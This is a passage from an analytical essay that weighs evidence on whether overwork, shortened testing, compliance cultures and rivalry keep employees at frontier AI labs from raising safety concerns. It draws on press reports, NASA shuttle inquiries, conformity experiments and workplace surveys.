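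By April 2025, testing time had shrunk further. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that staff and outside groups had just days to evaluate the newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing. Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. The company replied that those versions were basically identical to the final ones, that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

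Automation could justify some of the reduction in testing time. If software can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, a team does not need weeks to type them in. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to find, which suggests that people also need time to explore.

There is less evidence about test periods in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious cyberattack request they had verified. Independent checking failed in this case, but a shortage of time is only one possible cause. The testers who later described pressure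 before each release did not give a number of days. The pauses in August and September gave OpenAI's staff more time on some models, at least for a while.

### The cost of holding up colleagues

The engineer in the earlier example finds on Monday evening that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model due out on Friday. Repeating the test would take until the following Monday. If 60 colleagues have worked every day for a month and expect to rest after the launch, each of them will lose another weekend if she reports the mistake. In a team that kept normal hours, the same delay would be only a nuisance. Overwork can therefore make a concern harder to raise, even for someone who is not tired.

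The inquiries into NASA's two shuttle disasters examined how schedules affect safety decisions. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had planned to reach 24 flights a year, though far fewer had already stretched its staff and spare parts to the limit. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them and approved the launch. Some of the managers involved had slept very little, and the commission's specialists in human performance warned that NASA employees' willingness to work excessive hours could impair critical decisions.

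Challenger is a poor example of employees staying silent, though. The engineers warned of the danger and argued for hours with people who could stop the launch, but those people did not accept the warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. She argued that engineers and managers had grown used to damaged seals over many flights and came to see damage that should have alarmed them as normal.

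The second disaster, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, is a closer parallel. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) described how NASA was working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for a stage of the International Space Station. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email saying the refusal bordered on irresponsible, but he only showed it to a colleague and never sent it.

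Rocha's unsent email counts as silence in the strict sense, although he had already raised the matter by other routes. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and did not give tiredness or the deadline as a reason. The board's evidence that schedule pressure mattered is stronger for the managers, who had reasons to see the foam as a problem for future launch dates when they should have been asking whether the crew was in danger.

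Robinson's account is the closest thing to evidence of this effect inside an AI company. If he and his colleagues were too busy to consider major changes, anyone proposing one was asking for time that nobody had. Being short of time probably matters less for urgent, specific warnings. An engineer can report a wrong version number in two minutes, but persuading a company to hire nuclear safety experts and plan its launches differently could take a year of meetings.

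### Exhaustion and silence

Burnout is a state of lasting exhaustion and detachment brought on by work. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies with new surveys to examine how burnout relates to speaking up. It found that voice and silence are distinct, because an employee can make plenty of suggestions and still hold back her most serious worry. People who thought they could make a difference spoke up more, while people who felt unsafe withheld more. Burnout was tied more closely to silence than to voice.

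The three researchers proposed that silence mainly leads to exhaustion, rather than the other way round. In their account, people stay silent when they are on guard against a threat, and being constantly on guard wears them out. A researcher who has kept her doubts about a model to herself for six months may be exhausted partly for that reason, and a week's holiday would not help much.

Other research fits the usual assumption better. Ng and Feldman (2012), in *Employee Voice Behavior*, also pooled earlier studies and found that people under more stress at work tended to speak up less. They reasoned that people short of time and energy save what they have. However, most such studies use questionnaires to measure both stress and speaking up, and a bad manager could cause both the stress and the reluctance to speak. The studies are also mostly of ordinary workplaces, where people might be keeping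 quiet about a work schedule or a faulty process. An exhausted employee might still find the energy to report something she believes could kill people.

### Other ways to catch a danger

An employee's silence matters less if a colleague, an outside tester or software will find the same problem. The labs have all three, and their record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the staff on call let the test continue. In a later training run, the monitoring again raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether people responded to the alarm quickly and correctly. Tiredness could make those responses slower or worse, although nobody has shown that it did.

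These cases cannot establish how often back-ups fail, because outsiders hear about an alarm when something goes badly wrong but seldom when an engineer reads it and stops a test. OpenAI has promised to work more with outside evaluators, which could also reduce its reliance on any one employee, provided that the evaluators see models in internal use as well as finished ones.

The table separates the evidence about AI companies from the evidence borrowed from other workplaces.

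| Premise | Evidence from AI companies | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People who could notice a risk work long hours to launch dates | Several press interviews; Robinson's account | Not needed |
| Tiredness and short tests make them notice less | Reports on GPT-4o and on testing in 2025 | Hospital trials, with mixed results; the 1986 oxygen leak |
| Raising a concern costs time and delays colleagues | Robinson, on large changes only | Challenger and Columbia |
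| Exhausted people withhold more | None directly; staff reported the GPT-4o problem once they found it | Surveys that link burnout and stress to silence or less voice |
| Nothing else makes up for it | Two alarms in 2026 that did not stop a model in time | The 1986 oxygen leak, where a back-up worked |

The case that overwork makes people miss dangers is therefore considerably better than the case that it makes them hide dangers.

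### Rival explanations

Even if exhausted employees spoke up less, their long hours might not be the cause. Fear of the technology could exhaust people by itself, as the accounts of lost sleep and sick leave suggest. Employees exhausted by that fear have more to report than their colleagues, and their stress could prompt them to speak up. Robinson's worries seem to have pushed him towards speaking publicly.

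Commitment could also lead people both to work long hours and to speak up more. A researcher who believes that her work will affect the whole world may stay until midnight and also complain loudly when she thinks the company is getting it wrong. Robinson stayed for 12 launches and then criticised the company in a national magazine. A survey that compared people working long and short weeks might find that those with the longest hours speak up most, because they are more committed. The survey would need to follow the same people from ordinary weeks into sprints and back again to separate the effect of hours from that of commitment.

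Staff from these overworked companies have spoken out in large numbers. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that overwork keeps people from speaking up, and it clearly shows that long hours do not silence a whole workforce. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government for rules that would slow AI development, Infobae reported, and many more statements followed in September. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

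But signing a letter is very different from stopping a launch, because signing takes a few minutes, hundreds of others share the risk, and no colleague loses a weekend. People who resign before they speak up are also no longer working the long hours. And since speaking up and staying silent are separate behaviors, the engineer who signed the letter in July could still say nothing about the version number in October.

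A lab could study whether overwork keeps people from speaking up with records it probably already keeps. It could compare how many concerns each team raises in sprint weeks and ordinary weeks, adjusting for how much testing is under way. If teams raise fewer concerns during sprints, they might be noticing fewer problems or keeping more of them to themselves. To tell which, the lab could plant harmless faults in its test logs, such as an outdated version number, and later ask staff anonymously whether they saw them.

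## Pressure to agree with a leader's vision

A compliance culture is a workplace where people benefit from agreeing with the leadership's aims and are penalized for dissent, regardless of the written rules. Even with a full night's sleep and a month for testing, the engineer might still keep quiet about the wrong version number. Her colleagues believe in the launch, and she may not want to be the one who doubts it.

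"Compliance" here means going along with a company's leaders. In banks and hospitals, compliance departments check whether staff follow the law, and a strong culture of compliance in that sense is a good thing. Employees who disagree with leaders can suffer for it without being fired. They can be given a duller project, miss a promotion or find that colleagues stop inviting them to meetings, and the leaders may not intend any of this.

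From outside, a sincerely shared mission, ordinary management direction and obedience to safety rules can all look much like pressure to agree. People who share a mission agree because they believe in the aim, but they may still object. Hirschman thought that loyal members were often the ones who complained, because they wanted to repair the organisation rather than leave it. An executive who listens to an objection, rejects it and expects the team to carry on has done nothing wrong, unless the objection later counts against the person who made it. Obedience to safety rules can even protect a critic. If a rule requires testers to use the final version of a model, the engineer can stop Friday's launch by citing it, without questioning anyone's judgement.

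| | Why people go along | What happens to someone who objects | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance culture | They expect to gain by agreeing or lose by objecting | She loses work, standing or promotion | Staff criticise a plan in private and praise it in meetings |
| Shared mission | They believe in the aim | Colleagues argue with her and still respect her | Open rows about methods; critics who get promoted |
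| Ordinary direction | A manager has the authority to decide | The manager hears her out and decides | Decisions come with reasons; her next review ignores the row |
| Obedience to safety rules | A procedure requires it | She can use the rule to halt work | Executives follow the rule too, and launches slip |

A lab can fit several rows at once. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to compare the careers of people who disagreed with those of equally good colleagues who did not, over the year or two after the disagreement. No frontier lab appears to have published such a comparison, so outsiders have to rely on testimony about how the pressure arises.

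### Hiring for belief

A company can reduce dissent by hiring people who already agree with its leader's vision. Orosz reported that the start-up Lovable told applicants they "must thrive under high urgency, with AGI timelines approaching". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any mental task. Many founders think the first company to build it will leave nothing for the others to compete for. Orosz doubts this, and an engineer who shares his doubts would probably not apply.

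The effect of hiring for belief depends on the belief. Employees who think AI is dangerous will look hard for problems, but those who think their own company ought to build it will be slower to conclude that the company should stop. Many people at the labs hold both beliefs, and the two can conflict. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, judged the company by his idea of its mission. He complained that he had not signed up to release things and fix them afterwards, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024).

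### Rewards for builders

In September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published video interviews with current and former employees of the labs. The participants said that labs celebrated staff who built new models more than those who urged caution, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. They also insisted that their fears of extinction were sincere, not marketing. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the labs were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded".

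Builders could get more praise than testers even if nobody wants to punish caution. A launch is visible, but a tester who persuades the company to drop a dangerous feature has less to show at her annual review because the harm she prevented never happened. Ambitious colleagues who notice this would choose projects that lead to launches. This would meet the first half of the definition, that people are rewarded for going along, but it would not show that they are penalized for caution. Reuters gave no figures for pay or promotion.

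Palisade found its speakers through its contacts rather than at random, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account that draws on Palisade's own explanation. Members of safety teams were overrepresented. The organisation had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Palisade also broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month.

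Safety researchers are well placed to see how their companies treat safety work. They may also overestimate how much it is neglected, since people in most departments probably feel that other departments get more recognition. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, which could bias her in the opposite direction. Only one speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, so the series offers almost no evidence about that company.

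The way the speakers were selected matters less for their views on extinction, because a much wider survey produced a similar figure. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The research group AI Impacts ran the wider survey in December 2024, and the median answer to a question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was also 10 per cent, although only about a tenth of those approached replied. The selection matters more for what the speakers said about who gets celebrated, because nobody has run a similar survey on that.

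### Reorganisation

Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also took part in the Palisade project. She said that before she left in 2024, teams at the company were becoming more cut off from one another and it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. She also said that constant reorganisations at some labs made the dangers worse.

OpenAI dissolved several teams that worked on long-term risk: Superalignment in May 2024, Campbell's own AGI Readiness team that autumn, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The company described the last of these as a routine change at a fast-moving business.

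If a company moves six people who worry about the same risk from one team to six different product groups, they all keep the right to object. But each is now the only person in their group with that worry, and they have lost the manager whose job included raising it with senior management. A company could do this to weaken its critics, but it could also do it because it has grown from hundreds of people to thousands, or because safety staff catch more mistakes when they sit with the product teams. Campbell's account is therefore weak evidence of why she lost influence, though it is good evidence that she did.

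### Dissent as disloyalty

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave a rare first-hand account of how a leader reacted to a safety challenge. In February 2018, Musk was leaving OpenAI's board and gave a farewell talk to 50 or 60 employees. Joshua Achiam, who was 25 and had worked there for a few months, raised his hand and told Musk that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla seemed unsafe and reckless. Achiam testified that Musk snapped and called him a jackass, according to ifanr's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. Musk's lawyer suggested Musk might have wanted to push Achiam out of his comfort zone, but Achiam thought Musk was simply upset at the challenge.

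Musk punished Achiam's dissent with an insult, but it did him little harm. Two colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, rewarded him with a gold statuette of a donkey's hindquarters, inscribed with a message urging him never to "stop being a jackass for safety". He stayed at OpenAI for another eight years. Musk was already leaving, though, and it would have taken more courage to say the same thing to someone who would be writing Achiam's next review.

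In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter asking for better protection for people who report risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, said several of the current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". The anonymous signatures are evidence that some employees feared retaliation, but not that the company had given them reason to.

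In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, there is pressure on what people say to outsiders. He heard those fears as a colleague, so people did voice them to one another.

### The belief that rivals are worse

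Companies keep racing partly because each doubts its rivals' judgement and thinks it is better for the "responsible one" to arrive first, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Two of the largest labs were founded on similar reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that he and his co-founders started the company partly because they believed no single person should control AGI, and that Google seemed far ahead at the time (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders were putting market share before safety.

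Employees who believe the world is in more danger if a less careful rival gets ahead can come to see a safety concern as a threat to safety. If an engineer asks for another week of testing, her colleagues can feel they are right to ignore her because the delay would help that rival.

The argument may sometimes be sound, since a two-day delay over a trivial fault could be a mistake, and a company that never releases anything has little influence over the others. But the same reasoning applies to every delay, however serious the fault, unless the leaders say in advance what they would stop for. It also assumes that the rival would not slow down too. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem. According to Smartmania, he thinks they could stop on their own. Companies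 do sometimes hold back a release despite competition, as OpenAI did with a powerful model in September 2026.

### What one ally changes

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment that measured how far people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong. He put a male student in a room with others, usually six to eight, who were secretly working for him. Each person looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched it. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came.

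People doing this task alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Among the 123 students Asch tested, those who faced the group gave the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of the rounds where it misled them. About a quarter of the students never gave in. The size of the group mattered only up to a point:

| People giving the wrong answer | Student's error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
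| 3 | 31.8% |
| More than 3 | Little further change |

When Asch placed one truthful partner in the group, students answered wrongly only about a quarter as often. In one version, the partner picked a line that was even further off than the majority's, and the error rate still fell to 9 per cent. When the partner began agreeing with the majority halfway through, errors rose sharply again.

Asch's participants were strangers judging lines, with no salary at stake and nothing to fear after they left the room. The right answer was also obvious to them, whereas it is seldom obvious whether a model is safe to release, and people who are unsure have better reasons to defer to their colleagues. Asch's figures may be too high for present-day Americans. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies that used his task and found that conformity in the United States had declined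 since the 1950s. The effect of an ally is probably more useful for thinking about a lab than the exact percentages. Achiam received his statuette from two allies, but six worried people in six separate teams have no ally.

### Ten people who see the same danger

A lab might assume that someone will report any fault because many people see every test result. If ten engineers notice a fault and each decides independently, with a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

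Now suppose they all respond to the same pressure. On one day in five, criticism is acceptable and all ten speak, and on the other four days nobody does. Each engineer still speaks with a probability of 0.2, but the company now hears of the fault only 20 per cent of the time. Hiring ten more engineers under the same pressure would not change that, whereas it would raise the chance to 99 per cent if the engineers decided independently.

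Real teams will fall between the two. If a shared pressure silences everyone on half of all days, and each person speaks up independently with a probability of 0.4 on the other days, the individual average is 0.2. The company then hears of the fault about 50 per cent of the time. A questionnaire asking each engineer how often she speaks up would produce the same average in all three companies.

People outside the pressure therefore make a large difference to whether the company hears a concern. If nine engineers either all speak up or all stay silent, and the tenth decides independently with the same 20 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that the company hears rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The tenth might be an outside evaluator, or someone whose manager does not depend on the launch. This calculation leaves out the ally effect. If her speaking up made it easier for any of the others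 to follow, the company would also hear from more than one person, which might make the warning harder to dismiss.

### The letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within the week. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, later cited the employees' support, which he put at over 95 per cent, when defending the company against a former director's criticisms.

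Near-unanimity can mean that people agree or that they are afraid to disagree. Staff had reasons to believe in Altman, who had led the company to ChatGPT's success, and the board had told them very little about why it had removed him. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees had called colleagues late at night to ask them to sign, and that some felt pressured into it. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that staff were afraid to go against him because they had seen him retaliate. She was a party to the dispute, however, and was speaking about other people's motives.

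Court testimony from 2026 adds a fourth motive, fear that OpenAI would collapse. Mira Murati, then the company's technology chief, signed the letter. She testified that Altman had told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and at times deceived her. She still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped to remove Altman after months of gathering evidence, also signed. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them, Gold and Delouya reported.

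So at least two of the people who signed had grave complaints about the man whose return they were requesting. The letter is weak evidence of how many staff agreed with him, though it is good evidence that most preferred his return to the company's collapse. A secret ballot would have shown their views much better, because anyone could see who had signed the letter, and once several hundred names were on it, a missing one would have stood out.

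Calling the signatories compliant is also odd without saying with whom, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees publicly defied the board, which had legal control of the company. They showed that staff at a frontier lab can force a decision in a few days when they act together and the chief executive is on their side.

### Cognition and Windsurf

In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, along with some of its best researchers. Cognition, a competitor, then bought the rest of the company. About three weeks later, TechCrunch reported, Cognition laid off 30 people and told the remaining 200 or so that they could leave with nine months' pay or stay and expect six days a week in the office and more than 80 hours of work.

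Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, defended the policy in a post that Orosz quotes. He wrote that the company had "an extreme performance culture", that it told applicants so, and that many of its staff literally lived where they worked. He acknowledged that Windsurf's employees had not expected to join Cognition and that Cognition's way of working was not for everyone.

The offer was open about its terms, and nine months' pay is generous. It was closer to hard bargaining over working conditions than to punishment for an opinion. But it probably changed who was left to disagree. Employees who thought the hours were foolish had a strong reason to leave, and those who left could no longer raise any other doubts inside the company. Everyone who stayed had accepted the leader's terms, some because they could not easily find another job. Cognition is not a frontier lab, and nobody has reported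 that a safety concern went unheard there because of the offer.

### xAI under Musk

Accounts of Musk's leadership style go back to his time at OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk had "demotivated" important researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose when Musk left. Altman was Musk's opponent in the trial, so he had an incentive to describe Musk's leadership unfavorably.

The clearest named case at xAI is a minor one involving Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer. In February 2025 he posted a personal ranking of AI models for programming that placed xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He wrote that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. By his account, xAI objected that the post revealed confidential information, although Musk had already talked about the model in public. A company can fairly ask staff not to discuss unreleased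 products, but if xAI's real objection was to the low ranking, it was punishing him for an opinion.

In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a form of censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI and did not belong to a powerless department set up to calm outsiders. That approach can work in principle, but in practice an engineer with a concern needs to know whom to tell, and she may expect the chief executive to dismiss it if he regards safety as censorship. These accounts fit the definition of a compliance culture better than anything reported about the other labs, but they come from a handful of former employees, most of them unnamed.

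### Anthropic

Anthropic puts unusual effort into building shared beliefs among its staff. Amodei, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. He addresses the whole staff every two weeks, in talks that employees call "Dario Vision Quests". He said he tries to speak candidly and avoid corporate language. When a leader explains his views for an hour, employees have specific points they can dispute, but they also know very clearly what he would like them to think.

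Staff at Anthropic can talk freely about AI causing human extinction, but doing so is hardly dissent there. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the company on keeping models under control, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Anthropic itself was preparing to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee departs from the leadership's view by saying that the company should stop training new models, or that it is no more responsible than its rivals. Coxon made the second criticism on the day he resigned.

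In November 2026, Axios reported from more than two dozen anonymous interviews that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous and suspected their leaders of caring more about winning. Some wanted all new training to halt. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that other employees believed people would always be able to control the models.

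According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, both companies responded to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading that month, Amodei promised that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. The interviews suggest that employees argue about the central question of the company's existence, which is hard to reconcile with a compliance culture. The sources' refusal to give their names is more consistent with one, though many employers forbid staff to talk to reporters about unreleased products.

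A strong mission may even make Anthropic's leaders easier to challenge. Wiblin argues that companies give way to staff because they fear losing them. If so, a company that recruited people on the strength of its good intentions has more to lose than most.

### Meta and Google

At Meta, the complaints are more about fear than about belief in a leader's vision. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who worked on its Llama models, wrote an essay for colleagues as he left in 2025. The Information reported that he blamed frequent performance reviews and layoffs for a culture of fear, and wrote that most people in the AI division did not know what its mission was. He also said that Meta's leaders contacted him afterwards and were very positive about tackling the problems. Staff who do not know the mission can hardly feel pressure to believe in it, but they can still learn that it is safer to agree with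 whoever reviews their performance. Blankevoort himself shared his criticism only when he no longer faced a review.

Some Google employees publicly warn about the dangers of AI under their own names. Nanda called his estimate of the extinction risk "ridiculously high" on camera while working at Google DeepMind. One current and one former DeepMind employee signed the June 2024 open letter, on which Google declined to comment. Nanda's estimate was about AI in general, but Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, objected to his employer's agreement with the Pentagon, which NDTV described as permitting "killer drones", and left. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave too if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks.

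## How many stay silent, and how anyone knows

Nobody can count silent employees the way they can count critics who speak under their own names, as Nanda and Turner have, because a person who withholds a concern usually leaves no record of it. Rodney Rocha's unsent email about the shuttle Columbia became public only because investigators looked into the disaster.

Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they have kept quiet, and many will not answer. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports on two questions sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Only 44 (38 per cent) replied, and the write-up warns that people's views may have affected whether they responded. Suppose a survey of lab staff had the same response rate, and 82 per cent of respondents said they had stayed silent about a danger. The true share among everyone surveyed would be 31 per cent if all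 the people who didn't reply had always spoken up, and 93 per cent if all of them had stayed silent. Sending the questionnaire to ten times as many people would not narrow that range unless a larger share replied.

Employees may also stay silent because they have little to report. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the worries of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic. Malicious use was among the most common, at 10.6 per cent, and most of the researchers were not preoccupied with catastrophe. The sample covered AI researchers in general, and staff at frontier labs may worry more. An absence of reports could mean that a team has no concerns or that its members are afraid to raise them.

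### The Movchan survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports survey figures that Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, published in October 2026. Among the AI workers who responded, 82 per cent said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said this had happened more than once. As reasons, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing their shares in the company.

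These figures deserve little weight without a clear account of the method. In describing the findings on silence, Mousicos calls the respondents "AI workers" and does not give their number, name their employers or explain how the agency found them. An AI worker could be a researcher at Anthropic or someone who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. We would learn much less from fifty volunteers among the agency's own contacts than from a random sample of 5,000 lab employees. A commercial agency also gains publicity from a surprising number, which doesn't make the number wrong but is a good reason to want to see how the agency got it.

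If the agency recruited people online, some of them may not work in AI, since people sometimes lie about their jobs to qualify for paid surveys. Researchers also disagree about how often chatbots pose as respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) described a study in which Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, concluded that this was not yet a problem. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist whose own study had found that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, was not persuaded. He noted that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers test its tool for checking whether respondents are real.

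The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, although the headline on Mousicos's article mentions only safety. An employee with a capability concern might think the sales team is promising more than the product can do. Nearly one in four respondents said their company overstated what its AI could do. An employee with an accuracy concern might have noticed that a model gets dates wrong. Neither problem necessarily endangers anyone, so the share of respondents who withheld a safety concern could be much lower than 82 per cent.

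As Mousicos words it, the question also combines what people did with why they did it. An employee who said nothing because she was tired, or because a colleague had already made the point, has no clear way to answer. A "yes" also means only that someone has stayed quiet at least once, which reveals little about how often they do. Suppose every employee has a doubt in each of 20 meetings, with a random one-in-12 chance of keeping it to herself each time. The share who have stayed quiet at least once is then 1 − (11/12)²⁰, or about 82 per cent, and about 51 per cent have done so more than once. Those figures are close to the agency's, even though these employees speak up about 92 per cent of the time.

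If employees at another company each had only two doubts and a 58 per cent chance of keeping quiet about each, about 82 per cent of them would also have stayed quiet at least once. The second company would have a serious problem with silence, while the first may have none, depending on which doubts its staff kept to themselves.

### A similar share in ordinary workplaces

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found a similar share in a 2003 study of 40 people who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. In interviews, 34 of them (85 per cent) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The 40 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent.

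They often stayed silent about everyday matters such as a colleague's competence, a badly run process or pay. The most common reason, given by about three in ten, was fear that others would see them negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. A quarter thought speaking up would be pointless, and slightly fewer feared punishment, such as losing a promotion.

The 82 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that AI companies are unusual, even if it is accurate. Most people who have worked for a few years have probably kept quiet in a meeting when they should have spoken. But the two studies don't show that AI companies are normal either, because the 2003 interviews covered any important issue, whereas the Movchan question covered only three kinds of concern. If 82 per cent of AI workers really had kept quiet about that narrower range, they might be more reluctant to speak than the people in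 the earlier study.

The reasons differ too, although the comparison is rough. Being blacklisted by an industry is worse than being disliked by one boss, and the fear is plausible when only a handful of companies do the most advanced work. But if the agency gave people a list of reasons, some may have ticked "blacklisting" without having thought of it when they stayed silent.

Even if employees of frontier labs stay silent no more often than workers elsewhere, that could still be too often. An advertising agency loses some money when an employee says nothing about a badly run process, but the public may be harmed if lab employees are just as reluctant to mention a failed safety test.

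### Sixteen anonymous cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has counted disclosures instead. Its *Anonymous Sources* lists sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which, by its account, insiders raised safety concerns anonymously, mostly through journalists. AIWI took these from 30 anonymous cases it had selected and tracked. According to its *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, AIWI first identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, and has so far published these sixteen and six with named whistleblowers. It relied on public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not ask the companies for their side.

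Each case is a news story or a group of related stories, so sixteen is not the number of people who spoke. One case relies on a single source, and another on more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers who described users' requests for sexual images of children. The totals are also slightly uncertain, because the full list contains seven cases about OpenAI and six about xAI, while AIWI's summary lists six and five.

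Several entries are not safety concerns from lab employees. The account of xAI's contract with the Pentagon came from a former government contracting official. Nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, were the sources for a story about officials using Grok to monitor federal workers. One OpenAI entry concerns slow progress on building data centres, and another includes criticism that Joshua Achiam made under his own name.

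On a strict reading, perhaps five of the sixteen clearly involve company insiders describing a model, test or release that could cause serious harm. They are the shortened safety tests at OpenAI, Meta's rules on how chatbots could talk to children, an employee's changes to Grok's instructions at xAI, and two cases about sexual images at xAI. Meta confirmed that the document containing its rules was real and revised it. A few others are borderline. In one, xAI staff described 12-to-16-hour days and a rule to answer messages within 30 minutes, along with worries about safety practices.

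AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure", because it found sixteen anonymous cases in one year and six named ones over nearly a decade. But it selected both sets from a larger pool and plans to add more, so the ratio partly reflects which cases it picked. The count also stops in February 2026. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several current lab employees voiced their fears under their own names. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the pace of AI "frankly terrifying".

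Even a perfect count of anonymous disclosures could not show whether employees were becoming more afraid. In the invented example below, 100 employees have a safety concern each year, and the number who tell a reporter rises from 5 to 16.

| | Raise it inside the company | Tell only a reporter | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Second year, if staff are more afraid | 40 | 16 | 44 |
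| Second year, if staff are braver | 60 | 16 | 24 |

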